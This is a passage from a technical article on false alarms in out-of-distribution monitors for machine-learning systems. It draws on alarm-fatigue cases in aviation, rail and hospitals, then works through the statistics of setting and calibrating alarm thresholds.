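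If the system had been operating as originally intended, it would have given a warning about 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that this was enough time for the controller to contact the tower and for the tower to warn the crew (republished in FAA, 2022). It named the inhibited system as a contributing factor, but said the probable cause was the captain's poor briefing and flying of the approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor it.

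A working system might not have saved the flight. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) criticises the controller for no longer monitoring the aircraft after handing it over to the tower. Another radar display did show a low-altitude alert, from six seconds before impact until at least 23 seconds after it, but the controller didn't notice that the flight was in trouble. When a working warning system in the cockpit announced that the aircraft was sinking too fast, the first officer replied "sink rate okay". The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the crew had begun to climb at an automatic altitude call 12 seconds before impact. The NTSB's findings don't link the crew's inaction to earlier false alarms.

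The FAA restored the system 17 days after the crash, with its settings adjusted to produce fewer unnecessary alerts. About 18 nuisance alarms a day remained, but staff evidently had an option between excessive alerts and almost no protection, which makes the decision to inhibit the system harder to defend. A disabled warning can also go unnoticed for years, unlike frequent false alarms, which are obvious to everyone in the room. When the FAA then tested the systems at 23 sites with its own aircraft, it found another inhibited area it hadn't known about, at Florence, South Carolina.

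### Washington: 8,000 alarms a week

On the Washington Metro, the alarms stayed on but had become almost meaningless. On 22 June 2009, a train hit the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the collision to a faulty track circuit, the equipment that detects whether a train is on a stretch of track. The circuit had missed almost every train in the five days since technicians replaced a component and increased the transmitter's power. When one train stopped there, the automatic control system treated the track as empty and signalled the next train to accelerate.

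Software in the control centre compared the signals from neighbouring circuits and raised an alarm when the pattern made no sense. Each week it produced about 5,000 alarms for circuits that seemed to be wrongly reporting a train, and about 3,000 for circuits that seemed to be wrongly reporting empty track. Together, that is about one alarm every 75 seconds. Most came from about 100 of the system's roughly 3,000 circuits. Because these alarms were so common, the transit authority had classed them as minor, and the computer acknowledged and deleted any that controllers did not respond to within 60 seconds.

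Real malfunctions caused many of these alarms, so they weren't strictly false. A common one was a circuit that flickered between "vacant" and "occupied" with no train nearby, which was usually harmless. Such alarms resemble the benign triggers in security centres, but they still made it very hard to spot the one circuit that was failing dangerously.

The NTSB concluded that the volume of alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, and that no one could have expected them to foresee the collision. The investigators inferred this rather than measuring how controllers behaved. It was also unclear what controllers were supposed to do about these alarms, and their displays were not designed to warn of an imminent collision. The alarms might have been more useful to maintenance staff, who had five days to find the fault. Repairing the 100 worst circuits would have removed most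 of the alarms and made new faults easier to see.

The driver of the moving train had probably learned to trust automatic control, because it had stopped her train many times to keep it away from the one ahead. When it signaled the train to speed up, she had no reason to suspect that the track was occupied. In the terms used above, she relied on a system that had seldom failed, while the controllers had lost compliance with an alarm that was constantly going off. She did apply the emergency brake, but the NTSB found that there wasn't enough time to stop after the other train came into full view.

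### Hospital alarms and the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have the same problem on a larger scale, and staff call it alarm fatigue. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent, from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. They examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% false.

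There is some direct evidence that unnecessary alarms slow nurses down. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. A nurse took longer to respond to an alarm after meeting more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. This is closer to the laboratory results than to those from air traffic control. A nurse is often in another room when an alarm sounds, so checking it means interrupting other work. But the study is observational, and a busy shift could produce both more alarms and slower responses.

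Alarms based on machine learning can add to clinicians' workload. Epic, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use, supplied a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but detected only 33% of the sepsis cases. Its precision was 12%, so clinicians would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

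The model raised false alarms for about 17% of patients without sepsis. Raising the alert threshold would have reduced this, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and would then have missed more. Wong and colleagues expected the alerts to cause considerable fatigue, but they measured the model's accuracy, not how clinicians responded.

The health news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. The 2021 figures therefore describe the original version at one hospital system. A later study of that version, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), found that it was much less accurate when judged only on predictions made before clinicians began treating the patient for sepsis. Even a correct alert gives staff another reason to ignore later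 ones if it arrives after the doctor has acted.

### What users of an OOD monitor would face

These systems all warned about something in the world, such as a low aircraft or a sick patient, which users could at least try to check. None was an OOD monitor, whose alarms are about the model. A pilot who gets an OOD alarm on a clear day may look out, see an ordinary runway, and be unable to tell whether the network is about to fail or the threshold is too low. A conflict alert on a radar screen is easier to check, so the controllers' resilience may not carry over to OOD alarms. A pilot who keeps seeing nothing wrong could reasonably conclude that the monitor is useless, even if it has sometimes prevented an error.

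Few experiments appear to have shown people alarms from a real OOD monitor and varied how many were false. The closest are studies of how people respond when an AI system expresses uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the search engine's answers included first-person expressions of doubt, participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, though some still followed its wrong answers. This suggests that people pay attention to such warnings at first, but the experiment lasted only one short session, so it did not test whether they would still do so after weeks of needless warnings.

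## Why do monitors reject ordinary data?

Many false alarms result from how engineers set the threshold. They rarely have examples of every strange input a monitor will meet, so they often set the threshold using only ordinary data. They score a sample of ordinary inputs and place the threshold at, for example, the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of those scores don't exceed. The monitor will then flag about 5% of new inputs that are like the sample, even when nothing has gone wrong.

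### A rate chosen in advance

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) treats a monitor as a statistical test of whether an input is in-distribution. The false alarm rate is then the test's significance level, α, which the designer chooses.

A false alarm rate that the designer chose doesn't show how good the monitor is. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 monitors on six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a humanoid robot. They set the thresholds at the 95th percentile of scores from fault-free runs. Fourteen of the monitors then raised alarms on 4.7% to 5.1% of ordinary time steps. The other, which had a slightly different threshold rule, did so on 4.2%. The best monitor had an average AUROC of 0.958 and the worst 0.630, but both had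 a false alarm rate of 5.0%. After a fault began, the best monitor took 11 steps on average to raise an alarm, and the worst took 225.

A higher threshold lowers the built-in false alarm rate but delays or prevents detection. In their earlier lunar lander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues tested a monitor that predicts the lander's next state and measures the error. They set its threshold at the highest score it had given to any held-out ordinary data. The monitor was the best of eight at ranking faulty steps above ordinary ones. But of the 334 steps remaining after a fault began, it took an average of 272 to raise an alarm, counting runs with no alarm as 334.

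### Several checks on one input

The runway monitor built by Dario and colleagues checks brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, and flags an image that fails any one of the four checks. An ordinary image therefore has four chances to cause a false alarm. If each check flags 1% of ordinary images and the checks are independent, the monitor flags 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, of them. If each check flags 5%, the total is 18.5%. In general, *K* independent checks with a false alarm rate of α each have a combined rate of

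1 − (1 − α)ᴷ,

which is close to *K*α when α is small. The total is lower if the same images tend to fail several checks.

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) had already used these four properties on a drone flown in place of an air taxi. The drone's camera looked for people on the landing site. For one flight, they covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape to imitate a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the highest edge value with the tape was 0.01, while the lowest without it was 0.1. The edge check alone would have caught this fault, and the other three could only have added false alarms. They might still be useful, because a different fault, such as overexposure, could change the brightness instead.

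One remedy is to divide the tolerable false alarm rate among the checks. With four checks and a limit of 5%, each may flag 1.25% of ordinary inputs, which keeps the total at or below 5% however the checks are related. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a more refined rule. They convert each score into a p-value, the share of ordinary inputs that score at least as high. They then sort the *K* p-values from smallest to largest and raise an alarm if, for any *i*, the *i*th is at most *i*α/*K*, where α is the tolerable false alarm rate. With two checks and α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm if either p-value is at most 2.5% or both are at most 5%. If the scores may depend on one another, these limits must be lower to guarantee the rate.

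Adding the scores together and checking only the sum can fail completely. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, an unusual input raises one score by as much as it lowers the other, so the sum looks ordinary and the monitor flags such inputs no more often than ordinary ones. The Mahalanobis distance, which Torens and colleagues used to combine their four properties, avoids this failure and needs only one threshold.

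All of these remedies control the false alarm rate for a single input. Repeating a test over time makes false alarms build up in a similar way.

### New data from the same task

The calculations above assume that new ordinary inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Even when they do, a small sample can put the threshold in the wrong place. But new data from the same task often differs from the training data in ways that no sample of the training data would reveal.

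A training set can be large and still have little variety. The runway detector's 6,410 training images show only 22 runways, an average of 291 each. Dario and colleagues considered images of the same runway so similar that they kept them together in either training or validation. For a monitor that measures brightness and colour, the training set may be closer to 22 examples of a runway and its surroundings than to 6,410. A runway in pale desert could be brighter than all of them, even during an ordinary landing.

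Researchers disagree about which differences a monitor should accept. Covariate shift is a change in an input's appearance but not its content, such as different lighting. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes tests on "full-spectrum" benchmarks, which count inputs with covariate shift as in-distribution and so make the monitor's task harder. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a monitor should reject an input if covariate shift makes it unusable, as can happen particularly in medicine, but acknowledges that no universal boundary separates such shifts from acceptable ones. A new runway in clear daylight seems an easy case to accept, though, because a landing system that worked only on the 22 runways in its training set would be of little use.

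### Three monitors on 79 new runways

Dario and colleagues tested their system on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of them among the 22 used for training. They compared three monitors:

- The ODD monitor checks the operational design domain (ODD), the written set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. These include clear daylight, a fully visible runway and an aircraft inside a cone-shaped region on the approach. The monitor checks only the aircraft's position and orientation, using other sensors instead of the image.
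- The OOD monitor makes the four checks on the image.
- The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor aims to flag the model's wrong outputs, whether or not the input is unusual. It looks at values from the network's last internal layer and flags a detection if they fall outside the ranges that went with correct detections in training.

They counted the model as wrong if it missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70% of the total area the two covered, a stricter threshold than the more usual 50%. By this standard, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

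Three measures describe each monitor, all as shares of the whole test set. Safety gain is the share of images on which the model was wrong and the monitor raised an alarm. Residual hazard is the share on which the model was wrong and the monitor raised no alarm. Availability cost is the share on which the model was right but the monitor raised an alarm. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these measures.

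| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
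| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The OOD monitor rejected 19.1% of the images, and the model had been right on almost four-fifths of those (15.0% of all images). It rejected 20% of the model's errors and 19% of the images the model got right, so on this test set it barely distinguished between them. It caught about 91 of the 447 errors, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 85.

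Not all of these rejections are strictly false alarms, because the test set also contains images from outside the ODD. The researchers had removed such images from the training data, so a monitor could reasonably flag them. In the table's combined rows, the ODD monitor accepts 79.5% of the images, and adding the OOD monitor removes another 14.4% of the total. The OOD monitor therefore flagged about 18% of the images taken inside the approach cone, and the rate was about the same for errors and correct images.

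That 18% is the study's closest figure to a strict false alarm rate, and it is far higher than the thresholds alone would produce. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example threshold for each property. Even if each check flagged 1% of training images at each extreme, high and low, no more than 8% of training images would fail. Most of the excess probably comes from differences between the new runways and the 22 in training, although the smooth distributions fitted to the training data may also have been slightly inaccurate.

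On these images, the OMS monitor caught about as many errors as the OOD monitor but rejected fewer than half as many images that the model got right.

Using all three monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. The model was still wrong on 17.7% of the remaining images, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. Using only the ODD and OMS monitors lowered the error rate to 17.6% while rejecting only 28% of images. Adding the OOD monitor therefore caught more errors only because it rejected more images.

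The combined safety gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the monitors complement one another. This is weak evidence, because three monitors that each picked errors at random, at the same rates as these, would together have caught about 51% of the errors. The results on corrupted images are a better reason to use more than one monitor.

### The same monitor on corrupted images

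In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three levels of severity. The table shows how the OOD monitor performed at the mildest and most severe levels.

| Corruption | Errors caught, mild | Correct images rejected, mild | Errors caught, severe | Correct images rejected, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 85% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
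| Defocus blur | 30% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Fog | 37% | 41% | 96% | 94% |
| Frosted blur | 19% | 20% | 70% | 73% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | nearly 100% | 100% | 100% |

For every corruption except frosted blur, the OOD monitor caught at least 94% of errors at the highest severity by rejecting nearly every image. That can be the right response. Under severe noise, for example, the model was wrong on 82% of images, so rejecting them all lost few correct outputs. The OMS monitor caught only 6% of the errors there, which is a strong argument for having an OOD monitor as well.

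Rejecting most images is harder to justify when the model still performs well. In medium fog, the model's error rate was 26.1%, not much higher than the 20.2% on clean images, but the OOD monitor rejected 79% of the images. The model was right on three-quarters of those. With medium frosted blur, the model's error rate nearly doubled to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected only 19% of images, about the same as with no corruption. The monitor detects changes in four visual properties, which don't always match the changes that make the model fail.

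Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability of the monitored system is "insufficient for deployment in safety-critical systems". Their result shows that an OOD monitor can look excellent on corrupted images and still reject nearly a fifth of ordinary ones. They chose a simple monitor to illustrate the principle, so other monitors may not do as badly.

### Unfamiliar voices

A more elaborate monitor had the same problem with speech. In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) monitored neural networks that classify recordings as genuine or synthetic. They call their system a drift monitor, but it judges one recording at a time, as an OOD monitor does.

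The monitor takes the 1,024 internal features that the network computes for a recording and measures their Mahalanobis distance from two references, the genuine and the fake recordings in the training data. For each reference, a recording counts as close if its distance is within the 95th percentile of the training recordings' own distances. A recording passes if it is close to exactly one reference. The monitor raises an alarm if the recording is far from both (unfamiliar) or close to both (ambiguous).

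Two of the four detectors tested were trained on the ASVspoof 2019 benchmark and two on the newer ASVspoof 5. The monitor flagged 17.9% and 21.0% of test recordings from the detectors' own benchmark for the 2019 pair, and 78.0% and 81.1% for the ASVspoof 5 pair.

Prokeš and colleagues expected some of these alarms because the training and test parts of each benchmark have different speakers and speech synthesizers. They think the much higher rates on ASVspoof 5 come from its wide range of recording conditions and audio compression, together with the new kinds of fake. Genuine recordings had also shifted away from the training reference. The thresholds may have contributed too, because they were set using the same recordings that the network was trained on. The features of those recordings may be more tightly grouped than those of any new recording. Setting the thresholds on a separate calibration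 set, which is in-distribution data kept out of training, would avoid this problem.

Most of these alarms were unneeded, although the rates aren't pure false alarm rates, because an alarm on a fake from a new synthesizer is arguably justified. For example, one of the 2019 detectors accepted 3.2% of the fakes in its own benchmark as genuine and almost never rejected genuine speech. The monitor flagged 17.9% of recordings, and the detector's errors can account for at most 3.2 percentage points of that, so the detector had classified at least four in five of the flagged recordings correctly.

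In return, the monitor nearly eliminated the most dangerous error, which is accepting a fake as genuine. Without the monitor, one detector accepted 62% of the fakes in a collection of real-world recordings. With it, the share of fakes accepted without an alarm was below 1% in every test. Much of this reduction came from letting very few recordings through without an alarm. For example, when one of the ASVspoof 5 detectors processed the 2019 recordings, the monitor flagged 99.7% of them.

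Prokeš and colleagues consider this caution suitable for forensic work, where missing a fake is worse than reviewing extra recordings, and suggest adjusting the thresholds for other uses. Adjusting them may help less than it seems, because raising both thresholds makes fewer recordings count as far from both references but more count as close to both, which also triggers an alarm.

The alarm rate also depended on how the Mahalanobis distance was computed. The network's features vary widely in a few directions and hardly at all in others, so a tiny change in a nearly constant direction can produce a very large distance. To limit this, the researchers blended the covariance matrix with one that has equal variance in all directions. This cut one 2019 detector's alarm rate on its own benchmark from 28.1% to 17.9% but raised the other's from 9.4% to 21.0%.

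### Faults that look like normal operation

Engineers can also choose the detection rate they want and accept whatever false alarm rate results, which depends on how much the scores of ordinary and unusual inputs overlap. Mittag and colleagues measured false positive rates this way in their lunar lander benchmark. For each fault, they set the threshold to catch 95% of the time steps after the fault began, then counted how many of the same time steps in a fault-free run exceeded it. Averaged over nine faults, the false positive rate ranged from 37.8% for the best of the eight monitors to 80.6% for the worst. A monitor with random scores would have a rate of about 95%.

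These figures show how often the monitors raise false alarms when their thresholds are set low enough to catch nearly every faulty step. Few operators would choose such a low threshold, so the figures don't predict how often the monitors would misfire in use. The rate depends heavily on the fault. With noisy sensors, the best monitor had a rate of practically zero. With sensor readings that arrived up to ten steps late, the best rate was 84.6%, because a late reading is normal except for its timing. Mild faults are also harder to separate from normal operation than severe ones. The rate of 17.0% given earlier for altered dynamics was for the highest severity tested, and at the lowest it was 69.5%.

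Ordinary data can also change during a task. Mittag and colleagues compared the first third of fault-free runs with the rest, and six of the eight monitors tended to give the later steps higher scores. One of them separated early from late steps with an AUROC of 0.81. With a single threshold for the whole run, such a monitor would raise most of its false alarms late, which in a real landing could mean just before touchdown. In the follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues compared each score with the normal range for its time step. Their new monitor detected faults about 16 steps sooner on average this way than with one range for the whole run.

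Sometimes a score ranks inputs the wrong way round. In tests for *SABRE* (2026), a system that chooses among OOD monitors, several monitors based on the model's confidence did well on everyday photographs, but on images of human tissue they scored ordinary samples as more unusual than outliers. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, because a threshold low enough to catch most outliers would generally flag an even larger share of the ordinary tissue. Monitors based on the Mahalanobis distance remained reliable on tissue, but a hospital that chose its monitor by results on photographs would have picked one that failed.

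## What does a small training set do to the alarm threshold?

Ordinary data can be scarce in safety-critical work because each extra example may require another test flight or another patient's consent. A small training set can distort the score, making new ordinary inputs look stranger than the training inputs did. Even when the score is good, a small calibration set leaves the threshold uncertain. More data helps with both problems, but they need different remedies.

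### A score that fits its own training data too well

The Mahalanobis distance is a good example because statisticians can work out exactly how it behaves on Gaussian data. Suppose engineers estimate the mean and covariance of a monitor's 50 features from 100 ordinary training inputs. The squared distances of the training inputs average 49.5, but those of new inputs from the same source average about 104. With 1,000 training inputs, the averages are about 50 and 53.

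To see why, let *m* be the number of training inputs, *q* the number of features and x̄ the average training input. The estimated covariance matrix *S* is the sum of the products (*x*ᵢ − x̄)(*x*ᵢ − x̄)ᵀ over the training inputs, divided by *m* − 1. The squared distance of a training input equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of *S*⁻¹(*x*ᵢ − x̄)(*x*ᵢ − x̄)ᵀ. Adding up all *m* distances turns the products into (*m* − 1)*S*, so the total is the trace of (*m* − 1)*S*⁻¹*S*, which is (*m* − 1)*q*. The average is therefore

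*q*(*m* − 1)/*m*,

or 49.5 in this example. This holds for any data at all, so the average training distance can't reveal a bad fit.

A new input played no part in the estimates. Its deviation from x̄ has covariance (1 + 1/*m*)Σ, where Σ is the true covariance matrix, because x̄ has an error of its own. And for Gaussian data, *S*⁻¹ is too large on average, by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − *q* − 2). Multiplying these together gives an average squared distance of

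*q* × (*m* + 1)/*m* × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − *q* − 2),

which is about 104 for 100 training inputs. New inputs therefore have average squared distances (*m* + 1)/(*m* − *q* − 2) times those of the training inputs. The ratio is 2.1 with 100 training inputs and 1.06 with 1,000. The speech monitor described earlier has 1,024 features, so it would need nearly 20,000 independent recordings to get the ratio down to 1.06.

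*S*⁻¹ is too large because 100 points in 50 dimensions will, by chance, have far too little spread in some directions. If the true features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the estimated variance in the direction with the least spread is typically only about 0.1. A new input that lies a normal distance from the mean in that direction then looks about ten times as unusual as it should.

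Suppose the engineers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training distances, which is about 61. They expect the monitor to flag 5% of ordinary inputs, but it flags about 96% of new ones. At 10 images a second, that is about 34,600 false alarms an hour instead of 1,800. With 1,000 training inputs, the false alarm rate is still about 10%, twice the intended rate.

These percentages come from two standard distributions. *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) gives a rescaled Beta distribution for training points. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives separate alarm limits for the measurements used to set up a chart and for later ones. The limit for later measurements uses the F distribution, which accounts for errors in the estimated mean and covariance. In the example, that limit is about 160.

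A common shortcut is to set the threshold from the chi-squared distribution, as *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) does. This threshold is correct for Gaussian data when the true mean and covariance are known, but it doesn't account for errors in estimating them. With 50 features and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 67.5. If the mean and covariance are estimated from only 100 inputs, about 92% of new ordinary inputs exceed it. With 1,000 inputs, about 9% do.

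Raising the threshold to 160 brings the false alarm rate back to 5%, but the score still separates unusual inputs from ordinary ones less well than it would with the true mean and covariance. For example, suppose unusual inputs vary as much as ordinary ones but are centred at a squared distance of 50 from the true mean, or about seven standard deviations away. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a monitor with the true mean and covariance would detect 98% of them, while one that estimated both from 100 inputs would detect about 80%.

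### Setting the threshold on held-out data

Real features are rarely Gaussian, so it is safer to set the threshold on a separate calibration set. The usual rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that make few assumptions about the data. If there are *n* calibration scores and the target false alarm rate is α, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

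and the brackets mean rounding up. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses this rule for a robot's OOD threshold. With 100 scores and a 5% target, (*n* + 1)(1 − α) is 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th smallest score, or the fifth highest.

The *n* + 1 appears because *n* scores divide the number line into *n* + 1 gaps, and a new ordinary score is equally likely to land in any of them. With 100 scores, five of the 101 gaps lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/101, or just under 5%.

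That chance is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. For the set they did collect, the actual rate may be higher or lower. To find out by how much, we can replace each calibration score with the share of all ordinary inputs that score below it. If the scores are independent and continuous, these shares are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the *k*th smallest of *n* shares follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution. The actual false alarm rate is one minus the *k*th smallest share, so it follows a Beta(*n* + 1 − *k*, *k*) distribution. The table gives the results for a 5% target.

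| Calibration inputs | Threshold | Average true rate | Range covering 90% of calibration sets | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Highest score | 4.8% | 0.3% to 13.9% | 12% |
| 100 | 96th smallest | 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.9% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 951st smallest | 5.0% | 3.9% to 6.2% | Practically zero |

With 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation of the true rate of false alarms is about 0.7 percentage points. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) includes a similar calculation for a robot controller. A threshold set at the 961st smallest of 1,000 scores has about a 90% chance of giving a true rate between 3% and 5%.

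Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the theory on photographs of house numbers. They formed 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images, used each to set a threshold for a 10% false alarm rate, and measured the actual rate on the more than 520,000 remaining images. The 53 measured rates matched the predicted Beta distribution almost exactly.

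A lower target false-alarm rate requires more data. With *n* inputs and a target of α, the standard deviation of the true rate, as a fraction of the target, is roughly 1/√(*n*α), as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. This fraction is about 14% for a 5% target with 1,000 inputs, and matching it for a 0.1% target would take 50,000 inputs. Even with 1,600 inputs and a 1% target, the true rate has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

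### A guarantee for the calibration set one has

Bates and colleagues imagine a company that buys an expensive set of clean data and builds a detector from it. The conformal rule guarantees an acceptable false alarm rate on average across many companies with different data sets. But this company has only one data set, and if that set is an unlucky one, the threshold stays too low however long the detector runs.

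Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. They study neural networks that serve as fast substitutes for engineering simulations, such as those that predict the stress on an aircraft. Engineers want a separate margin of error for each region of the aircraft, but the data may include only a few points from some regions. The average guarantee then has little relevance to any one margin. An OOD monitor would have the same problem if engineers gave it separate thresholds for daylight, dusk and rain, since each threshold would get only part of the calibration data.

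A set-specific guarantee limits the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds the target. The engineers choose a small probability δ and use the lowest threshold for which that chance, calculated from the Beta distribution, is at most δ. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) automates this kind of search for two-class classifiers. With 100 inputs, a 5% target and δ = 5%, the threshold has to be the second highest score instead of the fifth highest. This lowers the average false alarm rate to 2%, but the monitor will miss more unusual inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the threshold moves only from the 50th highest score to the 39th, and the average rate is 3.9%. With fewer than 59 inputs, even the highest score is too low a threshold.

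These calculations assume that the engineers fix the target before they look at the scores. If they want to compare many thresholds and then pick one, they need a bound that holds for all thresholds at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of calibration scores below any threshold differs from the true share by no more than

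√(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)).

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, apply it to a monitor that converts each image into what should look like random noise and checks the result with two statistics. They use half of the calibration set to put the statistics on a common scale and the other half to set the threshold. With *n* calibration inputs in total, their upper bound on the false alarm rate is

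α + 4√(ln(4/δ) / *n*) + √(ln(2/δ) / *n*).

They held out 5,000 images for one of their models. For a 5% target and δ = 5%, the bound is 19.6%, although the rates they measured were close to the targets. Much of the gap is avoidable, because once the first half of the data has fixed the score, the DKW inequality needs only the second half, and the bound falls to about 7.7%. For a target fixed in advance, the Beta distribution gives a bound of about 5.7% with the same confidence.

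The DKW margin is also the same width at every threshold, so it works poorly for low false alarm rates. Suppose a new input scores higher than all 1,000 calibration inputs, so its p-value is about 0.1%. At 90% confidence, the DKW correction raises that to about 4%, so a monitor with a 1% target could never raise an alarm. Bates and colleagues propose a correction based on the Simes inequality, which raises the p-value to only 0.46%.

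Published benchmark results depend on finite samples too. Novello and colleagues corrected, at 99% confidence, the false alarm rates behind a standard set of AUROCs, and the AUROCs typically fell by one or two points. That drop can be larger than the gap between leading methods. On a benchmark with smaller test sets, the corrections were larger and more variable.

Uncertainty in the calibration set matters more when a system pools many inputs into one test, because every input is compared with the same calibration scores. Bates and colleagues studied Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, for batches three times the size of a large calibration set. The intended false alarm rate was 5%, but the actual rate was 20.5% on average and about 72% or more for the worst tenth of calibration sets. They derived a correction that brings the average rate back to 5%.

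### How much data a rare false alarm needs

A target of 1 false alarm in 1,000 ordinary inputs requires at least 999 calibration inputs. With fewer, the conformal rule requires a score beyond the highest one available, so only a threshold that never raises an alarm meets the target. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest score. The false alarm rate then averages 1 in 1,000 across calibration sets, but for any one set there is a 37% chance that the true rate is above the target and a 14% chance that it is more than double. Being 95% confident that a particular set's threshold meets the target requires 2,995 inputs.

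Testing has a similar limit. If the true false alarm rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so a test with no false alarms shows only that the rate is below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A monitor that accepts all 1,000 ordinary images in a test could still have a false alarm rate of 0.3%. At 10 images a second, that is 108 false alarms an hour. Verifying the earlier target of one false alarm per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours of ordinary footage without an alarm, even if every frame were independent.

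### Thousands of frames from a few flights

Frames are not independent, though. Suppose engineers record 20 two-minute landing approaches at 10 frames a second, which gives 24,000 frames. The frames of one approach share a runway, a camera, the weather and the time of day.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent observations that such data is worth. If there are *N* frames in total, *b* frames per flight, and a correlation ρ between false alarms on two frames of the same flight, the effective number is

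*N* / (1 + (*b* − 1)ρ).

With a correlation ρ of only 0.1, the 24,000 frames are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the standard deviation of the estimate is then about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.14 if all the frames were independent. Recording more frames per flight hardly helps, because 20 flights are equivalent to at most 20/ρ independent frames, which is 200 for a correlation of 0.1 and 40 for 0.5. The same applies to thousands of heartbeats from a few patients, or to the training images of only 22 runways in the landing example.

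The guarantees above fail for such data. The average guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Frames from a new flight don't meet this condition, because they resemble one another more than they resemble the calibration frames. The set-specific bounds of Bates and colleagues require the stronger condition that the data be independent.

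Randomly dividing frames between the training and calibration sets makes the problem worse. Most calibration frames then have near-copies in the training set, so they get low scores and the threshold ends up too low for new flights, much as if the engineers had set it on the training data. Keeping all frames from the same flight, site or patient in the same set avoids this.

Engineers can also calibrate by flight, applying the conformal rule to the highest score from each ordinary flight. With 20 flights and a 5% target, the threshold is the highest score in any of them, and the average chance that a new ordinary flight will have at least one false alarm is 1/21, or 4.8%. Operators care about this chance, and the method only requires the flights to be exchangeable. But the threshold may be so high that the monitor misses many out-of-distribution inputs, and meeting a target of one disrupted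 flight in 100 requires at least 99 calibration flights.

### Dividing the data between training and calibration

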